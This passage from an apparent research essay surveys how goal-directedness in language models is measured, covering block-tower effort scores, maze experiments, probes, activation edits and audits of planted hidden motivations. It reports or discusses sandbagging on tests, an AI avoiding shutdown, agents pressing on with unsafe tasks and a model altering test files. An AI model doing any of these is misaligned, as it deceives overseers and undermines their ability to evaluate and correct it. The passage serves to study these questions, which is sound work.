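The problem of *granularity*, or how finely to describe a goal, is more serious. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger? Does it want to eat the cheese now, or claim it and eat it later? If we separated the cheese into its ingredients, which would the mouse go for? Rajcic and Søgaard generalize these questions by describing a goal as a list of conditions and asking how to tell whether a system pursues that list or the same list with one more condition. No theorem about MEG helps with this, because two descriptions get the same score if they predict the same moves in the situations tested. A tester can offer the mouse cheddar and mozzarella, much as Langosco and colleagues made an agent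 choose between a red line and a yellow gem, but there will always be a finer distinction that nobody has tested.

The last example has two mice. Each smells the cheese and sees what the other decides, and they move at the same time. In the causal diagram, each decision affects the other, so the arrows form a loop and the usual method of calculating probabilities no longer works. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The mice may also be trying to outguess each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

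This objection is more about how hard the calculation is than about whether there is anything to calculate. The loop disappears if each mouse can see only what the other did a moment earlier, as is the case for real mice, because all arrows then run from earlier to later. We can also hold one mouse's policy fixed, treat it as part of the surroundings and score the other. That score would be valid only as long as the first mouse kept to its policy, which is a weakness where systems constantly adapt to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that most situations in which people worry about AI are like this.

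Because of these problems, they concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think the measures can still be useful if people state the assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. But they would rather simulate many interacting agents and study how goal-directed behaviour emerges.

### What a Martian would miss

Dennett disputed the claim that goals exist only in the mind of the observer. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they can predict everything on Wall Street by following the particles. They don't need to think of people as having goals, just as an engineer doesn't need to think of a thermostat that way. Suppose they watch a broker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. If they don't also see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect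 on the market, they have missed something real. Dennett concluded that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective".

The tester chooses cheese as the goal to measure, but the mouse's behaviour determines whether the score is 0.19 or 0. Two testers who choose the same variables and situations will get the same number. The score is objective in the same way as the speed of a train, which also depends on what we measure it against.

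In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. His examples were pictures made of 900 black and white dots, most of them showing five black bars with some dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. By this standard, the goal of a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time is real but noisy, like bars with many wrong dots.

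People may see goals where there are none, but the same criterion helps here: we can check whether the intentional stance predicts behaviour better than guessing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how even simple moving shapes lead people to see goals, and treats the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. An observer who saw a purpose in the triangle's random path would have found that the stance predicted its movements no better than guessing.

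Dennett conceded, however, that there might be no deeper fact about which of two accounts gave a person's real beliefs. He compared this to two people betting on a series of dots. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern that makes fewer errors but takes longer to apply. Both may get rich, and Dennett saw no reason to call only one of the patterns real. Similarly, two accounts of someone's beliefs and desires might predict equally well for years and still disagree about a momentous act. The observer would then choose between them on practical grounds.

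This also suggests a reply about how exactly to specify the mouse's goal. Dennett used a joke to show that language pushes people into stating desires more exactly than they have them. A customer orders baked beans, the waiter asks "How many?", and the customer has no answer ready, because wanting beans isn't wanting a certain number of them. A mouse can't state anything, so there may be no fact about whether it wants cheddar or cheese. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the similar point that beliefs may be real even though there are limits to how exactly anyone can specify their content.

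Dennett's reply succeeds against the claim that nothing objective is left to measure, but it leaves a problem for the argument about AI risk. That argument depends on a goal predicting what a system will do in a crucial situation that nobody has observed, such as its first real chance to avoid being switched off. Two accounts of the system's goal that have predicted equally well so far may disagree about that situation, and on Dennett's view neither has to be the true one. He thought this possibility was negligible in practice for people, because they have so many connections with the world that few interpretations fit all of them. How far that applies to a given machine depends on how varied its interactions with the world are and how many of them testers have seen.

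*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out a further obstacle with language models: we are often unsure of both their goals and their beliefs, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. With an animal, we can usually assume that it wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and work out what it believes from what it does. Saying that a language model's goal is to reduce the error it was trained to reduce may be no more useful than saying that every animal's goal is to pass on its genes, which animals don't think about. MEG doesn't remove this difficulty. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring how strongly a language model is directed at the text it produces would reveal little, since its actions consist of text. A more informative score needs an outcome beyond the text, such as whether a program runs or a file ends up in the right folder.

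## Language models building towers of blocks

A mouse that reaches the cheese four times out of five scores 0.19 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, regardless of why it failed the fifth time. It may not care much about cheese, or it may care a great deal but have a poor sense of smell. Most people would call the mouse less goal-directed only in the first case, and the tests that Shimi, Campolo and Collman drew from the literature fit that judgement, since they require only minimal competence. The same confusion arises with language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a consistently failing agent may have the goal but lack the capability.

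Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, deliberately measured competence and intention together. They defined goal-directedness as the ability to steer the world toward an outcome, and gave competence more weight because an agent that can't reach a harmful goal does less harm. In one simulation, a model had to make the most profitable business decisions within a budget. GPT-3.5 Turbo earned less than GPT-4o, largely because it kept overspending. But GPT-4o also did badly when the most profitable choices were illegal or went against the company's values, probably because its training discouraged such choices. So a low profit could mean that a model failed to find the most profitable choice or that it found the choice and avoided it.

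### Results compared with ability

In April 2025, Tom Everitt, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the capabilities it has for a given goal. Their score is

G = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the average result the model would get if it used its capabilities fully.

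Suppose the goal is to build a tall tower. Random towers average 15.0 cm, the model's towers average 16.4 cm, and they would average 17.0 cm if the model fully used its capabilities. The score is the model's improvement over random divided by the improvement it is capable of, which is 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.7. The tallest tower anyone could build doesn't affect the score. A stronger model that averages 16.5 cm but could average 17.4 cm scores only 1.5 / 2.4 = 0.63, even though its towers are taller. A weak model scores 1 if it averages 15.5 cm and that is the most it can manage.

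The score is unreliable for models that can barely beat chance. If a model using its full capabilities would build a tower of only 15.2 cm, one extra millimetre of height raises its score by 0.5.

### Blocks and a noisy ruler

Everitt and colleagues gave each model a simulated table with three, four or five blocks. The model wrote commands, one per message, to pick up a block, stack it on another or measure it. Each of the four main tasks consisted of steps that the model could also do separately.

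| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks that reveal its capability |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating the height of one block |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Find a good division and build it | The same three, and building towers to a given plan |
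| Combined task | Measure the blocks, find a good division and build it | All five |

Measuring is the tedious part, because every reading contains random error. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks and got 9.68, 7.92, 8.15 and 10.43 cm. It measured the first and last again and this time got 7.08 cm for the first, less than its readings for the two blocks it had rejected. The model kept going until it had measured each of the two four times, then built the tallest possible tower.

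Repeated measurements make it easier to tell which block is taller. Suppose readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and one block is 1 cm taller than another. Someone who measures each block once will pick the wrong one about 24% of the time. With four readings of each, the figure falls to about 8%. The number of measurements was unlimited, so a model whose only goal was a tall tower had good reason to keep measuring.

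To find R*, Everitt and colleagues ran a simulation that put together each model's results on the subtasks. For the combined task it works like this:

1. Give every block an estimated height, using an error the model made when estimating a height was its only job.
2. Draw at random as many divisions of the blocks as the model managed to list in a separate test.
3. Add the model's usual errors in working out heights, and find the division that then looks best.
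4. Add its usual mistakes in choosing a division and in building one.
5. Record the true height of the lower tower, and repeat the whole procedure many times to get an average.

The result is the tower we should expect from a model that does each step of the large task as well as it does that step in isolation.

### Less care in a larger task

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per setting. Most performed worse than their capabilities allowed, and none was fully goal-directed on information gathering or the combined task. Their main weakness was that they took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring height was only a step toward building a tower than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements,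 added "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built a suboptimal tower.

The score separated trying from ability. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built as well there as when building was the only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly from a given plan but did no better than the others on the plan-and-execute task, so they scored lower.

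Language models often get worse as a conversation grows longer, which might explain the shortfall without any lack of effort. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, at least as long as the one in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did worse because of the length. Length therefore isn't the full explanation, but leading a model through the steps also tells it what to do next, which would help a model that loses track of its plan as much as one that makes little effort.

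An experiment on newer models suggests that losing track matters. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to complete a set number of small jobs, such as finding 100 different items of a certain kind in a software repository. The jobs were kept fairly easy so that agents would seldom fail for lack of ability. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI, running GPT-5.4, finished many tasks when the target was 50 items, but only three out of nine in each condition when it was 100.

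Much of what looked like giving up early was probably a failure to keep track of which jobs remained. If the agents were only giving up, forbidding them to stop should have solved the problem. Cai and colleagues tried this in a version where the agents had to make small edits and checks, and the agents still completed none of the tasks, as before. When a program outside the model recorded which jobs remained and steered the model back to them, success rose to between 25% and 50%. The program did part of the work, so this isn't a pure test of memory.

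### Whether fewer steps mean less effort

Doing less work may also be sensible. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro the same tasks both in separate fresh sessions and in long sessions of up to 40 tasks. In the long sessions, the models wrote 20% to 60% less text per task. On tasks that imitated a personal assistant's work, the reduction began with the second task, long before the session became too long to handle.

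Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed close to their usual average accuracy, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points. On the programming tasks, all three opened fewer files. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 needed fewer because they already knew the code from earlier tasks. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its work further, made broad changes early and altered existing test files about ten times as often as in fresh sessions. If we counted only the amount of work, all three would seem to be slacking, even though only DeepSeek v4 Pro clearly lost accuracy.

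The number of measurements a model takes can also be a misleading sign of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues used it as a second indicator, and it ranked the models in nearly the same order as the main score. In *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), a model has 60 noisy measurements with which to find the best of 160,000 candidates in a simulated laboratory, so measuring the same candidate again uses up a chance to try a new one. On an artificial set of candidates, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements on repeats, GPT-6.1 Sol used 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%. A simple scripted rule used 24% and ended with a better candidate than any of them.

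The three models that repeated most lacked ideas for new candidates. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, they repeated far less, and on real protein data two of them found much better candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro measured too little. In 78% of its campaigns on the artificial set, it chose a candidate it had measured only once. Lack of effort hardly explains this, since it sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round. We can't calculate Everitt's score for these models, because Karim and Keon didn't test the component skills separately. But their results show that a model can measure too much or too little for reasons unrelated to how hard it is trying.

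### Encouragement

If a model is not using its full capabilities, encouragement should improve its performance, but it can't supply a missing skill. In the information-gathering task, Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter and there was no point in bothering. The first message improved its towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its capabilities allowed.

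In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in five older models, including GPT-4o. Telling a model that a task was meaningless or futile reliably reduced its effort and the quality of its answers, but messages meant to motivate it had mixed effects.

Newer models respond more clearly to encouragement. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. Some prompts included a plea to do well because the competition was important. A panel of other language models, which didn't see the prompts, preferred the work written after the plea in 76.8% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The effect was strongest for essays, at 84.0%, and weakest for translations, at 61.8%. A model already doing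 its best could not have improved, so these models were not doing their best without the plea. Some of the improvement may be padding, though, because the judges tended to prefer longer texts, and the encouraged essays were on average 17 words longer and the failure reports 66 words longer.

### Diligence with any goal

The models ranked in roughly the same order across Everitt's four tasks. This suggests that the score reflects a lasting trait, somewhat like conscientiousness in a person, and not only the wording of each prompt.

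That is a different kind of consistency from the one in Grace's gloss, which we have read as serving the same end in different situations. A model that scores 0.9 when the prompt asks for a high tower might also score 0.9 when it asks for a low one, like the coffee robot that switches to tea as soon as its owner does. The score measures how faithfully a model pursues whatever goal it receives, but not whether it would keep pursuing any particular goal after the prompt changed.

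Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals given in the prompt. Companies also train models to be harmless, keep answers short and finish in reasonable time, so a model that stops measuring after one reading may be serving one of those aims well. People also weigh an assigned task against saving energy. A model that scores 0.7 may therefore be pursuing one goal half-heartedly or balancing several goals carefully.

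Zhou and Ackerman tested whether goals outside the task affect how well a model performs. They had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and worked out a ranking that predicted 94% of its further choices. Then they told the model that if its text won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome it had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. But when a win would have paid for something plainly harmful, the models wrote worse than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor. So a model can rank outcomes coherently without working toward the ones it prefers, while an aversion that probably comes from its training can make it look less capable than it is.

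### What the score takes for granted

The method works only for tasks that split into steps, and only if performance on the whole task can be calculated from performance on the steps. Most of the tasks that worry people, such as running a company or evading oversight, do not split this cleanly. Everitt and colleagues answer that goal-directedness seems to be a stable trait, so measuring it on suitable tasks should give some indication of it on others. Their evidence for that stability comes from a single simulated world of blocks.

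A model must also understand how the steps fit together, or its failure will show poor planning instead of a lack of effort. In the records of the runs, the models nearly always seemed to understand this. However, the prompts for three of the four tasks needed a hint before all the models reliably understood that their first division might not be the best.

The most delicate assumption is that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. Suppose a model could build towers averaging 17.0 cm with full effort but makes only a moderate effort on every task, including the subtasks used to estimate its capability. The simulation then gives an estimate of only 16.4 cm, and the model scores a perfect 1 by building towers of that height. Everitt and colleagues reply that if small tasks needed as much motivation as large ones, the models would have scored 1 or the length of the conversation would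 have explained the shortfall, and neither happened. This is good evidence that the models took less care over large tasks, but they may not have taken full care over small ones, in which case the true scores are lower than the published ones.

This limits one of the uses that Thomas Kwa proposed in *GDM paper*, a forum post about the work. He thought an unexpectedly low score might reveal *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test. The score could reveal this if the model held back only on the whole task, but a model that also held back on the parts would appear weak and fully goal-directed. Kwa also suggested using the score to find tests on which a normally diligent model isn't trying, which has the same limit.

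Kwa's main criticism was that the test is "mostly saturated". He put Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%. Someone who replied agreed, and found it interesting that the paper instead stresses how far models fall short. Kwa's figures can't describe every task, because Gemini 2.0 Flash fell well short on information gathering even after encouragement. But on tasks where the best models of early 2025 already scored close to 1, the test leaves little room to show that a later model is more goal-directed.

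He also doubted that the test measures the kind of goal-directedness scheming would require, which he expected to have more to do with instrumental reasoning. The useful steps in the block tasks are obvious and harmless, and the tasks test only whether a model will make the effort to measure again. A model could do that every time without ever reasoning about acquiring something for later use. This objection seems right, and harder tasks of the same type wouldn't answer it.

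### Trying too hard

More goal-directedness may not always be better for the task, though a score whose ideal value is 1 also suggests that it is. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that more is always better for capabilities but not for propensities, the tendencies that govern how a system uses its capabilities. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best on average. An overly cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. In their model, success is most likely when the propensity lies within a certain band, and less likely on either side of it. Capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

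Persistence can be excessive in the same way. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents on tasks where carrying on was unsafe, unreliable or impossible, and found that they showed an intention to carry on anyway in 80.8% of cases on average. Here too, differences in competence made the results harder to interpret. The small models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B looked safer because they were less able to finish what they had set out to do. They completed the undesirable action in only about a fifth of cases, compared with 45% or more for models such as GPT-5.

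## A language model in a maze with a key that opens nothing

The block-tower experiments separated a model's ability from its effort by comparing a whole task with its parts. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking inside the model as well as at its results. They had a model move through mazes, some of which contained a key, so their experiments bear on both of Grace's marks.

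The model was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small one whose weights OpenAI has published. Before each move it received a text drawing of the whole maze, with one symbol per square, and it replied with up, down, left or right. Its instructions were to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. The grids were 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from empty rooms to mazes without loops. Arghal and colleagues made ten for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times in each. They showed it the whole grid because models did badly when part of the grid was hidden. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, revisited squares and walked toward dead ends it had already seen, which made it hard to tell whether a model was planning badly or had only a weak goal.

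A move counted as right if it lay on a shortest route to the goal. In the smallest grids 97.3% of moves were right, and in the largest 78.7% were. Every move was right in empty rooms, compared with 66.6% in the densest mazes. Part of the drop in denser mazes comes from the measure itself. In an empty room, two of the four moves usually bring the goal closer, so a model moving at random would be right almost half the time. In a maze without loops, only one move is right, so random moves would score 25%, still far below the model's 66.6% in the densest mazes.

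### The same maze turned round

Next, Arghal and colleagues altered the grids without making them harder. They reflected each one, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal. All four changes preserve the grid's size, the density of its walls and the length of the shortest route. Across 300 pairs of grids, none made a statistically significant difference. For the share of right moves, the p-values ran from 0.18 to 0.84. This means that if the changes had no effect, chance would produce differences this large at least 18% of the time. The estimated effects were also small.

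Rotating the grid changes which moves are correct, so a model that does well in both versions can't be repeating the same moves. The evidence for this is the model's high accuracy, not its equal accuracy in the two versions, because a model that moved at random would also do equally well in both.

The test could also overlook a real bias. If the model slightly prefers going right, it will do better when the goal is on the right than when it is on the left. If goals are equally common on both sides, reflecting the grids will improve the model's performance on about half of them and worsen it on the other half, so the test will find no overall shift. Comparing each move with the model's move in the mirror-image position would show the bias more clearly.

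The rules and the goal stayed the same throughout, so the altered grids are more like new starting points for the marble in its bowl than like tic-tac-toe with the rules reversed. They support the claim that the model consistently acted toward the goal it was given, in one kind of maze and with one kind of prompt.

### With a door and without one

In a second set of mazes, Arghal and colleagues added a key. The model picked it up by stepping on its square, and could then open any locked door. The team ran each kind of maze about 100 times.

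| Maze | Runs that reached the goal | Right moves | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two routes are equally short, with a key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, with no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

The model always fetched the key when it needed it, and picked it up only 17% of the time when there was nothing to open, so it mostly treated the key as a means. An observer who treated resource gathering as a mark of goal-directedness would count those unneeded pickups as evidence of it, though they did nothing for the model's only goal.

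When the maze had no door, fewer than 3% of the model's moves were wrong, and 75% of those went toward the key. The 75% doesn't necessarily show a strong pull toward the key, because it comes from so few moves and depends on the maze's layout. If the key lies down a side passage, almost any wrong turn leads toward it.

When the two routes were equal, taking the key added no steps, and the model took it about two times in three. That is well above half, but half is the right comparison only if the model has no preference between the routes when neither contains a key. Arghal and colleagues also found that paths with and without the key shared only 65.6% of their squares on average. But the model's choices are partly random, so two runs through the same maze would also differ.

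The figures hardly support their conclusion that the attraction to the key lowers success. The gap between 71.4% and 75.5% is about four runs in a hundred, which could easily be due to chance. The share of right moves was slightly higher with the key present.

Unlike Langosco and colleagues' key-hoarding game agent, GPT-OSS-20B did not learn its behavior from rewards in these mazes. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override this association.

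The model's attraction to the key may instead come from the prompt, which describes keys and doors at length, shows an example maze with both, and stresses that the player must pick up the key before opening a door. A reader who assumes that instructions are there for a reason might well fetch the key to be safe. One could test this by telling the model that a spoon opens the doors. A useless spoon should attract the model as much as a useless key if the attraction comes from the prompt, but less if it comes from games. The model also ran on its low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have stopped the detours.

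### A map inside the model

Arghal and colleagues used a *probe* to find out how the model represented the maze. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text.

1. Give the model a maze and record its activations at the last three tokens before it starts to reason.
2. Add the coordinates of one square.
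3. Train the probe, over many mazes, to say whether that square holds the model, the goal, a wall or open floor.
4. In a new maze, apply the probe to every square. The answers together form a *decoded map*.

A small neural network used as a probe got about 70% of squares right, while a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, never exceeded 39%. The neural network probe tended to mark several squares around the goal as the goal. According to Arghal and colleagues' conference slides, its best single guess in the largest grids was exactly right only 20% of the time but was on average less than two steps from the goal.

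They then checked the model's moves against this map, because a wrong move may come from a false belief about the maze rather than a weak goal.

| Side of the grid | Moves right in the true maze | Moves right by the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right by the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
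| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were correct according to the map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the failures came from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The other columns make this less convincing. If the map showed what the model believed, and the model acted on its beliefs, its moves should fit the map better than they fit the true maze. At every grid size, they fit the map slightly worse. The published figures imply that in the smallest grids, about 9% of moves were right only in the true maze and about 1% were right only according to the map. In the largest grids, both figures were about 13%.

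Some mistakes would also count as correct moves on a map with random errors, because in open spaces two of the four moves are usually right. We need to know how many mistakes would count as correct on such a map before we can say how impressive 57.9% is.

Arghal and colleagues think the map fits badly because they reduced a blurred location to a single square. When they allowed three, five or ten possible positions for the model and the goal, the map fitted more moves than the true maze did. But every added position can make another move count as right, so the fit was bound to improve somewhat.

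The poor fit may have a simpler explanation. The maze drawing stays in the prompt, where the model can use it at any time, so the model doesn't need to copy the whole layout into the three tokens that the probe reads. The decoded map may therefore be only a rough, partial record of the information available to the model.

Even a perfect map would show only how the model represents the maze. A model instructed to avoid G would have to represent G's location as accurately as a model instructed to reach it. Identifying the goal would require finding an internal difference between those two models.

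### Reading a plan

A plan is closer to a goal than a map is. Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so it could not base later moves on its own earlier guesses. The probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned, and 66.5% of the time from those recorded afterwards. For longer stretches, the earlier activations were better. From them, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. Reasoning seems to shift the model's activations from the layout of the maze toward the next step.

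Random guessing is a weak baseline here because routes contain straight stretches. A probe that decoded only the rough direction of the goal could predict "up" five times and do much better than 0.1%.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that predicting a model's future output is never enough to show planning. A probe could predict the output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but nobody would say that this model plans. For planning, they require an internal representation of the planned word that causes the model both to produce that word later and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". In the larger Qwen-3 models, they found components that represented the coming noun. Switching these off made "an"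 less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. When the same models wrote rhyming couplets, they often chose a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

Evidence of this kind exists for some game-playing networks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The paper goes beyond reading the planned moves with probes and traces how the network's components build up the path.

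### Editing the activations

Arghal and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B used the information their probes could read from its activations. They ran it on pairs of mazes that differed in the position of the model or the goal, chosen so that no move was right in both. They then copied activations from one run into the other and checked whether the move changed. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying all layers at once did. In a control where the same move was right in both mazes, copying left the move unchanged all 144 times, so the edits were not simply disrupting the model.

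The failed edits included the tokens and layers from which the probe had read its map, so the map can be read there but has not been shown to affect the model's move. The successful edits are weaker evidence than they seem, because replacing every layer at the squares that differ is close to showing the model the other maze, which would be expected to produce the other move. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many layers, and they leave the search for a smaller successful edit to later work.

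Information can also be readable where the model doesn't use it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets whose first line ends in a word such as "fright". In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyme the model would use in the second line. They replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of cases in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept using the last word of the first line.

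Sometimes editing a single layer is enough to change a model's choice. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and worked out how much it preferred each one. They trained a linear probe to predict these preferences from the model's activations. They used the probe's weights as a direction, adding it to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. Depending on the sign and strength of the edit, the model chose the first task anywhere from about 1% to about 99% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

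Gilg and colleagues first searched for the best layer, and the effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26. Arghal and colleagues tried three layers, so they may have missed one that matters. The two experiments also changed different things. Representing a preference between two tasks may take only one number for each task, while a change of maze affects which of four moves is right at every square.

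However, the direction Gilg and colleagues found seems to represent whatever the current persona favours, not a fixed goal. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the same probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, and pushing the model along the same direction could make it more evil.

### A thousand small networks

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a critique by Rajcic and Søgaard, reports a failed attempt to find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clusters of points, but the clusters were in different places. They then used a linear and a non-linear classifier to predict from each network's weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a fair test, both classifiers did no better than chance.

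Rajcic and Søgaard explain this by *multiple realisability*, the idea that systems with the same goal can work in very different ways inside. Two mice's brains may use different methods to pursue cheese, and one mouse may have several. They add that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow has no inner representation of cheese, and an astronaut heading for the Evening Star may not know that it is Venus.

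The experiment provides little evidence about probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, because it used raw weights and compared separately trained networks. Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, point out that the neurons in a network's hidden layers can be reordered without changing what the network does. A layer of ten neurons has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so two networks that had learned exactly the same thing could have quite different lists of weights. A classifier that treats the first number in every list as if it had the same role will do poorly even if the weights contain the answer.

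In this case they probably did contain it. Multiplying a linear network's layers together gives a single matrix that describes everything the network does and stays the same if the hidden neurons are reordered. Networks that separate different clusters should usually have different matrices. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifiers might be at fault, but take the failure of both kinds as a sign of a deeper problem. Methods designed to handle reordering do better. Heo and colleagues used one on much larger vision networks to predict, from a single layer's weights, which categories each network had been trained to recognise.

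*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) shows that reordering a network's neurons also reorders its activations, so a probe trained on one network can't simply be applied to another that was trained separately. Arghal and colleagues avoided this problem by training and testing their probes on a single model. Xu and Rivera, whose method Rajcic and Søgaard criticised, compared activations from copies of Llama 2 that all started from the same weights, which should keep most neurons in corresponding places.

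The philosophical arguments hold up better than the experiment. If the same goal can take many forms, a probe that finds it in one model may miss it in another, so a negative result can't prove that a model lacks the goal. The point about goals outside the system also applies to the maze, because the prompt makes G worth reaching, even if the model's activations record where G is.

### Goals that researchers planted

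Some newer studies give a model a goal and then try to find it, which avoids the question of what goals a model really has. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to push an agenda on certain topics, such as promoting a made-up brand of dessert or defending Ptolemy's astronomy. Its method compares a model's activations with those of other models and picks out the components that the other models' activations can't account for. Suppressing these components cut the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none and left ordinary answers free of it.

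This shows that the components help cause the behaviour. It doesn't show how, because any such steering may change several things at once or work by an unintended route, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. A model that praises one dessert whenever food comes up may also have something closer to a habit than a goal.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test. One copy of a model learns to describe activations in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. A description is good if the rebuilt activations closely match the originals. Auditors used these descriptions to study a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. They had to name the motivation without seeing the training data that had implanted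 it. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without the descriptions.

The test suits the intuitive notion well because the motivation connects acts that otherwise have little in common, and Bennett required such a connection before we may speak of desires. But the auditors failed far more often than they succeeded, even though they knew there was something to find. Anthropic also found that the descriptions sometimes mention things that were never in the text. An auditor can catch such an error by rereading the conversation, but has no similar way to catch a false description of the model's goal.

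## Language models making the same choice in different circumstances

Researchers can't yet read a language model's goals reliably from its activations, so most of the evidence about them comes from its choices. If a model has a steady goal, its choices should stay compatible when the options, the wording or the length of the task changes. Some studies find that capable models' choices are largely consistent in this way, and others find that a trivial change of format makes their choices inconsistent. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies varied different things and defined consistency differently.

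### One ranking for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated the question ten times, then calculated the percentage of the time that a model chose each outcome.

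They then looked for a utility function behind the choices. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The language model then chooses x over y with probability

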